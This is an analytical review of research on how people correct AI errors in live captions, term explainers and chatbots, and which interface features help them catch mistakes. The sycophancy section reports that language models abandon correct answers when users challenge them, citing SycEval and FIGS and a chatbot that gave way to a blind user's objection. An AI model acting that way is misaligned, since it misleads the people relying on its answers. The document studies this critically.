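Correcting a system through its explanations can also teach people how it works. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) asked 77 people to spend 30 minutes improving a classifier that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. Of these, 37 could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words the classifier used and how much each one counted, and could add words, remove them or change their importance. Unlike the face detector, this system responded to feedback. It showed the effects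 immediately, and people could undo their changes to the words.

Afterwards, people read short messages and explained how a similar classifier would label them. Those who had worked with the explanations scored 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the others. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. But the test was partly unequal, because the researchers gave only the first group a list of the classifier's important words to consult. Both groups did badly on questions about how the number of messages already in each folder influenced the classifier, even though the explanations had covered this.

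People who had the explanations found the software slightly more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6), and their reported workload did not differ significantly. Kulesza and colleagues did not measure trust. They also tested how well people understood the classifier, not the messages, so the study does not show that correcting an output helps people understand its content.

Still, this kind of understanding could make trust more selective. If correcting cards taught the listener that the explainer often ignores the rest of a sentence, she would have good reason to doubt its definitions of everyday words like "recall", but could still trust it with words that have only one meaning.

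### Editing a language model's work

With language models, people can sometimes correct an error before it has any consequences. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an assistant, built on GPT-3.5, for tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. The model writes a plan, the user edits it, and the model then carries it out step by step in a simulation, with the user involved. This differs from both kinds of experiment above because the user can see a specific mistake, as with a badly placed box, and can also prevent it from affecting the result. Neither the forecasting experiments nor the face experiments show how this should affect trust.

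Text also makes reliance harder to measure, because people can accept part of a draft and change the rest. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of an interface that helps people check a language model's answers about research papers, measures trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how little people change the model's draft:

reliance = 1 − (words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version)

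The formula ignores common words such as "the" and "did" but keeps "not". A score of 1 means the person made no changes that the formula counts.

Suppose the draft reads, "The trial did meet its target", when it did not. Only "trial", "meet" and "target" count. One editor corrects the claim by adding "not", which also counts. She has made one change in four counted words, so her reliance is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Another editor changes "target" to "goal" and leaves the false claim alone, so her reliance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. By this measure, the editor who missed the error relied on the AI less than the one who corrected it.

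*PaperTrail* treats all edits alike because it tests whether showing people the evidence behind an answer changes how much they edit. A study of corrections would need to count separately the wrong statements people fixed and the correct ones they kept.

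## What remains of an error after it has been corrected?

After the listener at the engineer's meeting corrects the "recall" card, she may keep thinking in terms of the version she read first. The term explainer may make the same mistake the next time the engineer uses the word, and a colleague may have already pasted the first version into an email.

### In the reader's memory

People who accept that a claim was false often keep reasoning from it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports the classic experiments on it. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the first, in which American students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a cupboard. One group read that someone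 had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later that the cupboard had been empty. The other group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the messages about equally well, but the first group mentioned the flammable materials more often in their explanations.

Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Each person answered six questions about the fire by dividing ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the retracted claim. People who had read the claim and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 for people who had never read the claim. An even split would give it 15, so the second group hardly favoured it. The effect was less than half the size of the original, and the sample was small. Neither experiment was live, since people read at their own pace, and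 the researchers tested only what people inferred from the text, which is one part of comprehension.

Correcting the error quickly may not help much. In the 1994 experiments, people made as many inferences from the false claim when the correction came immediately as when it came later. If this holds for live tools, an explainer that withdraws a wrong card after a few seconds could still leave some readers with the wrong idea.

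An earlier paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), tested why retracted claims keep their influence. Sixty-one students read versions of the warehouse story. Those who read that there were paint and gas cylinders in the cupboard, with no correction, made an average of 3.9 inferences involving these materials. Those who also read the correction made 3.4, not significantly fewer, although 80% of them remembered the correction. A third group read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They made an average of 1.1 such inferences, although most of them remembered the detail about the shop. A claim apparently has to explain something in the story before people use it in later reasoning.

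When the researchers asked directly what had caused the fire, only 13% of the students blamed the paint and gas. A comprehension test that asks "What does 'recall' mean here?" could therefore miss the effect, because a listener might give the right definition and still assume later in the talk that the product is unsafe.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, the researchers gave some people a new explanation along with the correction.

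| What people read | Inferences from the paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct mentions of the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cupboard held paint and gas | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The same, then a message that it was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same, then that it was empty and there were signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| The cupboard was empty and there were signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

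The correction alone made almost no difference. The correction that also mentioned signs of arson cut inferences from the false claim by more than a third, although people still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often. Fewer people remembered the correction when it came with the new explanation (75% versus 95%), so having another explanation seems to have mattered more than remembering that the first one was false.

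This is a reason to expect a fabricated explanation to outlast a wrong label. The tag "product recall" only names a category, but the sentence about a safety fault gives a cause, which the listener can use to make sense of what comes next, such as a manager's worried question or a plan for more tests. Deleting the sentence doesn't give her another explanation for the question and the tests, but learning that the model misses more objects in night-time images does.

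But Johnson and Seifert did not compare a corrected label with a corrected explanation, because the information about the shop was true and nobody retracted it. A label can also suggest a cause by itself, since most people know why companies recall products, so the difference between the two kinds of error may be small.

Researchers also disagree about what happens in memory. On one account, the false claim and the correction both stay in memory, and a person has to retrieve the correction whenever something brings the claim to mind. On another, people fail to revise their mental model of the event. *The continued influence effect and situation models* supports the second account. Either would be a problem for someone who has to take in the correction while still following a speaker.

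### Which corrections leave less behind

Corrections seem to work better when they repeat what was wrong. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tracked people's eye movements as they read fictional news and found that retracted claims had less influence when the text explicitly reminded readers of the original claim. Live captions and cards often replace the old words without comment, so a reader may not connect the new version with the mistake.

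But a reminder might mislead people who never saw the error. Laurent and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which some people read only a correction, which said that a cupboard "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty. These people mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had read the original claim. Laurent and colleagues point out that people may think of such materials without prompting, so this result is hard to interpret. Someone who joins a meeting late, though, could learn about the imaginary product recall from the correction.

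Explaining how the mistake arose does not seem to add much. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) compared corrections that blamed deception or an honest error with corrections that only identified the claim as false, and in their second experiment they found no evidence that the explanations made a correction more effective. So a note that the software misheard the speaker may be no better than a plain correction. Warnings in advance work somewhat better. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on retracted claims if they had first read a detailed warning about the continued influence effect. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes is much less specific.

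All of this research used errors in written reports. The closest test with an AI error is *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), in which 120 people talked to a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later a web page, an "expert" chatbot or Drew itself corrected the claim. Belief in the claim fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but people considered Drew more trustworthy when it corrected itself.

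Sen and Lee asked people how much they believed the claim, but did not test whether they still reasoned from it. They also had no comparison group that never heard the claim, so it is unclear whether the corrections brought belief down to the level it would have been without it. During the corrections, people were asked for their reasons, challenged with evidence and invited to reflect, which is much more than a live caption can do. The idea that a fabricated explanation from an AI tool persists longer than a wrong label is therefore an inference from the research on news reports.

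### In the software

The effect of a correction on the software depends on where the software stores the correction. Some corrections, as in Kuhn and colleagues' study, change only the displayed text and leave the software just as likely to repeat the mistake.

A correction can also affect the rest of a session. A chatbot sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so the model can take the correction into account. The model itself does not change, and the correction has no effect on a new conversation unless the tool saves it. A saved vocabulary list, like the one that got the system in *OSynth* to write "ArcBus", lasts longer, but it also works by giving the model extra information.

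Retraining goes further, because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Every later session then starts from the changed model.

In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2025) used live caption corrections to retrain a speech recogniser. Speech recognisers often do badly with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, whose pronunciation and rhythm are rare in the training data. In the study, 12 such speakers each read five scripts of about 600 words aloud over a video call while one of six hearing partners corrected the live captions or flagged doubtful words. After each of the first four scripts, GPT-4 wrote a short phrase around each word the partner had corrected. If the recogniser had written "fok" for "fork", the phrase might be "She picked up the fork from the table." The speaker recorded the phrases, and the system retrained a small version of Whisper on the recordings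 in less than a minute.

The median word error rate fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% on the fifth. All 12 speakers had a lower rate at the end than at the start, though some speakers' rates rose between individual rounds. The retrained models also did better than both the original Whisper model and a version trained on about five minutes of other people's atypical speech.

Each speaker recorded about five minutes of speech, not counting the time spent reading prompts, re-recording and waiting. The hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or flags per session. Speakers called the recording tiring but were willing to do it for important occasions such as work meetings, and they expected to need less of it over time. One partner focused on recurring errors, which makes sense when a correction will affect later captions.

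After this work, the captions still had about one error for every three words. The partners corrected captions live, but the speakers read from scripts, and the researchers measured accuracy without testing anyone's comprehension. They also didn't compare the method with recording five minutes of ordinary sentences, so it is unclear how much it helped to use the corrections to choose which words to practise.

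AdaptiveSound, a phone tool from 2023, applied a similar idea to sounds. Deaf and hard-of-hearing users corrected its labels, and it adapted its recogniser to their surroundings. Someone who cannot hear a beep has to see or otherwise find out what made it before correcting the label.

### When the correction is wrong

The longer a correction's effects last, the more it matters whether the correction is right. EvolveCaptions has some protection against wrong corrections, because the speaker can reject a partner's correction and the system does not train on the correction itself. If a partner types the wrong word and the speaker doesn't notice, the speaker then records a phrase containing that word, so the recording and the text still match. The mistake wastes a recording but does not train the recogniser to confuse two words.

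When a chatbot makes an error, no speaker can confirm what it should have said. It may drop a right answer because the user objects, as ChatGPT did when a blind woman questioned its answer about the scent of her spray bottle. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students said a chatbot would rework a problem the student's way even when that way was wrong. A chatbot may also ignore a valid correction, and another of their students described one that kept returning to a solution that had already failed.

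*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine when challenged. The models went from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. *SycEval* counts both as sycophancy, for a total of 58.19%, although a user who points out a real mistake wants the model to change its answer.

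Shoufan and Esmaeil misreport this result, writing that models changed correct answers to incorrect ones in approximately 59% of cases, about four times the true figure of 14.66%. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong, so it is lower than the rate at which models change right answers to wrong ones. For example, if a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and then changes 15 of the right ones to wrong ones, it has changed 15% of all its answers but 25% of the right ones.

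Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated the test with 400 of the questions on a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They report results for the strongest challenge, in which the user contradicts the answer, claims expertise, gives a justification and cites a made-up source. When GPT-4o graded the answers, as in the original study, 47 went from right to wrong and 46 from wrong to right. When the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, 19 went from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right.

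The researchers then read the 20 of the 40 changes found by Gemini that their own method, which scored whole conversations, did not count as sycophancy. In nine, the model had properly corrected a wrong answer. In the other 11, it had kept its right answer, often after a polite concession, but Gemini had marked the new wording as wrong. So at most eight of the 19 apparent reversals were real, or 2% of the 400 questions. The paper describes the other 20 changes, which both methods flagged, as abandoned right answers, but its own counts do not allow for that many.

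The estimated rate for one set of answers fell from about 12% to 5% to 2% as the grading improved. Some of the 14.66% in the original study may also be grading errors, since that study relied on GPT-4o for grading. These results don't show that the problem has gone, because they come from one model answering questions with known answers. A live tool often deals with things that only the people present know, such as what a company's initials stand for, so the model has less basis for rejecting a confident user's mistake.

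### In other people's records

An error can also spread before anyone corrects it. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested this with software that drafts medical notes from conversations. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes by omitting, changing or adding information. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial versions of this software. One tool's notes contained 11 of the mistakes (55%), and the other's contained 12 (60%).

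When a patient's throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both notes recorded a burning throat. Mistakes in interpreting the patient got through much more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician:

| Whose words the interpreter got wrong | First note-taker | Second note-taker |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The clinician's | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The recordings contained the patient's Spanish, so the software had a chance to recover what the interpreter lost. The first note-taker sometimes did. For example, it recorded a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. A clinician who doesn't speak Spanish could not catch the interpreter's mistake when checking the note, because the note would match what she had heard.

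A correct note can also hide an error that is still affecting the patient. In one consultation, the clinician recommended two painkiller tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes listed six hours. Rabotin and colleagues reasonably counted this as a mistake that had not spread, but the patient went home with the wrong instruction, and anyone reading the record would think the patient had been told six hours.

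In another case, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools. Rabotin and colleagues counted such invented denials as interpreter errors that had spread. Without these denials, the rates would be 45% and 55%. The study measured only the software's notes, which no clinicians edited. Its 20 scripted mistakes are too few for a precise estimate.

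Correcting one of these notes would not correct earlier copies or any that people had already made from it. Likewise, if someone changes "ARC plus" to "ArcBus" in a meeting summary, the error remains in the transcript and in any email that quoted the first summary. A new summary made from the transcript may repeat it. To prevent that, someone has to correct the transcript and then replace everything that depends on it, which requires knowing where the copies went.

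Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated what happens when AI systems keep writing from one another's texts. Four language models wrote short articles over five rounds about 12 facts, using source material in which the false version of each fact outnumbered the true one by three to one. In one condition, the models also received AI articles from the previous round, while in the other they received more source material instead. By the last round, reusing AI articles had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points.

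The two results are consistent because a writer can attribute a false statement to "some reports" and still keep every detail. The article becomes more cautious, but the next writer still receives the whole claim. These effects varied in size between facts and models, and AI models did most of the judging.

Liu also removed the false details from the reused articles but left the outside material unchanged. Later articles repeated the errors on the 12 facts about as often as before, because the outside material still contained the false version.

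## Which interface features help people find and correct errors?

An error often has lingering effects even after it is corrected, so it is better to catch the "recall" card before anyone has used it. Several interface features might help, by giving people something to check an output against, by warning them or slowing them down, or by having another person check it.

A feature can help people catch more errors by making them doubt every output, so it also matters how many correct outputs they reject and how long they take. In the main experiments below, people judged finished text or estimates and did not have to follow a live event. The researchers measured reliance or the number of errors people found but did not test comprehension.

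### Evidence beside the output

A term explainer could show the speaker's sentence next to its card. A listener who missed the percentages could then read them in the sentence and see that they don't fit a product recall.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of evidence. They asked 162 US adults to check details that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the third had only an explanation written by a language model.

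| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 2% | 5.4 |

The percentages are approximate, calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate.

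People with the AI explanation were fastest but missed more than half of the errors. They accepted almost every right answer, so their overall accuracy was 80.8%, not significantly below the 85.7% of people with the full article. They were just as confident in their judgements.

This was a harsh test of AI explanations because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. An AI that looked for evidence on both sides might have helped more.

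The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people did better with the full article than with the AI explanation. People given three paragraphs tended to reject too many of these longer answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them.

Other studies also support giving people evidence they can check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they had links to sources. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

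Half a minute is too long to spend on a card during a talk, but a single sentence takes much less time to read than three paragraphs. A more serious problem is that the sentence would come from the tool's own transcript, so if the recogniser has written "ARC plus" for "ArcBus", the sentence will contain the same mistake as the card. Slides or a company vocabulary list would be a more independent check, but captions often have no written source to show.

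### Several outputs side by side

Blind people sometimes check a description by running the same photograph through several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that automates this. It has three AI models describe an image three times each. One version of the tool merges the nine descriptions into a single text that includes the alternatives, such as a table top that is "marble or glass or wood". Another lists which details the models' descriptions share, which conflict and which came from only one model.

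Fifteen blind and low-vision people used the tool to look for unreliable claims about nine images, spending up to four minutes on each. They saw a single description for three images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the two combined versions for the remaining three.

| What people saw | Wrong or speculative claims flagged, per image | False alarms, per image | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
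|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.76 |
| Combined versions | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.93 |

People flagged about five times as many unreliable claims with the combined versions as with a single description. But nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors, so some of the increase may be because there was more to find. The counts do not measure what share of the errors people caught.

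Still, when people had several descriptions, they clearly used the differences between them, and inconsistency was the reason for about 95% of their flags. When they had only one, they more often objected to missing detail or hesitant wording, which are poor guides to accuracy. One woman considered a chart description very reliable because it sounded factual, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors in the study.

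Disagreement between models can also mislead people. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Agreement can reassure people too much. One woman said she felt "pretty secure" about anything the models all agreed on.

Most participants preferred the short summary of agreements and disagreements. Screen readers read text aloud in order, so participants had to remember each description in the plain list to compare it with the next. Even the summary would be too slow for live video. Chen, Iyer and Pavel suggest using sound instead, such as a softer or questioning voice for doubtful claims, but have not tested this.

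Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by transcribing each recording twice. A live captioning tool could apply the same idea in the background by running two recognisers and marking only the words on which they differ. The reader would then have one text to follow, though it would contain marks.

### Marking doubtful words

A speech recogniser or language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. A tool can highlight the words with low probabilities. For a word made of several pieces, one method averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

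uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

If a word has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the formula gives it an uncertainty of 0.4. This measures how probable the model rated its choice of words, not whether the statement is true. The model could assign a high probability to every word in the false sentence about a safety fault.

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues describe an earlier study by Berke and colleagues of captions that highlighted or otherwise marked words the speech recogniser was unsure about. The marks could be useful, but they could also be distracting. Distraction is a particular problem for deaf viewers, who also have the picture to watch. They can tell from a mark that a word may be wrong, but they can't tell what the speaker said.

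Newer tests with language models show that uncertainty marks can increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and people could open links or search the web before deciding. Some saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or a red background behind doubtful words.

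Marking words in the AI's answers raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. They accepted more of the right answers (88.6%, up from 82.7%) but also more of the wrong ones (57.3%, up from 51.7%). Their accuracy and the time they took did not change significantly. They may have agreed more often because they assumed the unmarked parts of an answer were safe. Some found the marks a helpful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

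With the diagram, people searched the web for only 25% of the questions, compared with 34% without it, but the diagram did not change how often they agreed with the AI. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking. The single score for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

Villavicencio and colleagues did not correct the AI's overconfidence, so better estimates of uncertainty might have helped people more. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, which makes it hard to tell whether the level of detail caused the differences.

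### Disclaimers and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared marked words with two other features. In the experiment, 400 people answered two LSAT reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice at random, so half of it was wrong on the LSAT questions.

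One group saw a reminder to verify the information under every piece of advice. Another saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. This is a cognitive forcing function, because people had to work out the answer before they could accept the advice. The table covers the LSAT cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

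| Feature | Wrong advice resisted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 48% |
| Implied answer | 63% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to reject more of the right advice, though that increase was not statistically significant on its own. The disclaimer was the only feature that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and the evidence for this was not strong (p = 0.04). None of the features significantly changed how many questions people got right.

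Rejecting correct advice matters more when a tool is usually right. Suppose an explainer shows 1,000 cards, 50 of them wrong, and people respond at the rates in the table. With highlighting, they would catch 9 more errors but reject 133 more correct cards. With the disclaimer, they would catch 6 more errors and reject about 48 fewer correct cards. These numbers are only an illustration, because people might behave differently with a more accurate tool, and a newcomer often has no first answer to compare with the card.

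The disclaimer's advantage did not carry over to the bean-jar task. With the implied answer, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many ignored the advice. The share who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, people given the implied answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw it in full. Highlighting took extra time on both tasks, while the disclaimer added little.

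Confidence was a poor indicator of whether people had decided well. Across the LSAT groups, people gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. The disclaimer helped a little. Among people who followed the advice, those who saw a disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

Other evidence on disclaimers is less encouraging, including the trial with medical students that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times, but someone using live captions at work would see it all day.

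### Questions that make people stop and think

Another cognitive forcing function is to have the AI ask a question about its own suggestion. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested this feature and five others by giving 108 people 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. People answered each question first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six features.

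In the second step, the AI suggested a wrong answer in 203 cases where the person had been right at first. The person's next answer was wrong in 94 of these cases, which shows why people might need help.

Questions from the AI did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), and people rated them less easy to use and less useful than plain text explanations (3.9 compared with 5.4). The questions also gave people more to process than any other design. Accuracy did rise significantly when the screen showed how confident the AI was, together with an estimate for the person.

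Only 18 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from questions. Its results for trust are also unclear. The text reports a significant fall in trust after the AI's questions, but the table gives those figures for a different feature, a chart of past performance. The study therefore does not show that questions help people judge when to trust an AI.

The evidence is better for cognitive forcing functions in general. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2021 study of nutrition decisions by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that these functions can reduce over-reliance. But requiring people to answer first did not significantly help in an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues.

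A live explainer could prompt the listener with the question, "Does 'recall' mean a withdrawal from sale or a measure of performance?" This would at least show her that the word has two meanings, but she would have to choose between them while following the talk.

### Practice on errors

People could instead learn about a tool's weaknesses before the event, when there is time to think. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI advised them and highlighted the words its advice was based on. The advice was right for 80% of the reviews in the main task.

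After ten reviews, most participants did a practice session based on debugging, the way programmers find and fix faults in code. For each of eight more reviews, they corrected the AI's highlighting, said whether its advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. The others just judged eight more reviews. Everyone then judged a final ten.

The practice did not work, and accuracy among people who had practised fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases, down from 38%. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, keeping a correct first answer in 61% of cases, compared with 64% before. They also got no better at estimating how often the AI was right.

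One likely reason is that the AI was right in only half of the practice reviews, so people saw it perform much worse than it did in the main task. Across the whole experiment, including the group without practice, people thought the AI was right on fewer than six reviews in ten. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the experiment took 51 minutes on average.

The AI was a small text classifier, much simpler than current language models. Still, the result suggests that practice should either include errors at a realistic rate or make clear that they are unusually common. Practice would take no time during a meeting, so it is worth testing again with the kinds of error a particular live tool makes.

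### Giving the corrections to someone else

Kuhn and colleagues' experiment suggests that the main reader should not also be the editor. The editor has to be able to check the source, so captions need an editor who can hear the speaker, and the "recall" card needs one who knows machine learning, such as one of the engineer's colleagues.

Readers could still help find errors by pressing a button to mark doubtful captions for an editor to check. Marking a caption takes less time than correcting it, and a reader may notice a contradiction the editor missed. No study described above tested this with readers who depend on the captions.

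A correction helps people reading live text most if it arrives before they read the mistake. One way to do this is to delay the text by a few seconds, but that doesn't reduce the amount of editing. Suppose someone speaks 150 words a minute and the speech recogniser gets 4% of them wrong, which is six errors a minute. If an editor needs 15 seconds to find and fix each one, every minute of speech takes 90 seconds to correct. A single editor would fall further behind however long the delay, so the captions would need two editors.

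The right delay also depends on the viewer. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues cite a BBC study in which people who could hear some of the speech were much less tolerant of delays and errors. A tool could therefore give them immediate text and give people who rely on the captions alone a slower, corrected version. But the discussion may move on before someone reading the slower version can reply.

If nobody needs the text immediately, the editor can do much more. Captioners of recorded programmes can go through the text several times to fix errors, timing and speakers' names. Editors could check meeting notes the same way before anyone circulates them. This would not help the person who misunderstood "recall" during the talk, but it could keep the mistake out of other people's records.

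### Comparing the features

In the table, the second figure in each pair is for people without the feature, with two exceptions. The figures for paragraphs and AI explanations compare them with a full article, and the figures for practice compare people with their own earlier results. The tasks differed too much to compare rows directly. Empty cells mean the studies did not measure the effect. The last column is a judgement based on how each feature works, because none of the experiments tested these features in a live tool.

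| Feature | Errors caught | Cost in time | Risk of under-reliance (right outputs rejected) | Fitness for live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant paragraphs | 81% against 74% | 33 against 46 seconds | 16% against 9% | Good if cut to one sentence |
| AI explanation as evidence | 40% against 74% | 25 against 46 seconds | 2% against 9% | Poor, because it hides errors |
| Combined descriptions | 2.0 against 0.4 per image | | 0.3 against 0.1 false alarms per image | Poor as text; sound is untested |
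| Marked words in captions | | | | Uncertain; can distract |
| Marked words, medical answers | 43% against 48% | No significant change | 11% against 17% | Uncertain; may reassure too much |
| Marked words, LSAT | 62% against 44% | Longer | 48% against 34% | Uncertain; may cause too much doubt |
| Disclaimer, LSAT | 56% against 44% | Little | 29% against 34% | Easy to add, but people may stop noticing it |
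| Implied answer, LSAT | 63% against 44% | Longer | 42% against 34% | Poor |
| Questions from the AI | | | | Poor |
| Practice beforehand | 61% against 64% | None during the event | 70% against 62% | Possible, but failed in its one test |
| Another person corrects | About a third of caption errors removed | | | Good if someone suitable is available |
| Delayed text | | Length of the delay | | Depends on the viewer and the need to reply |
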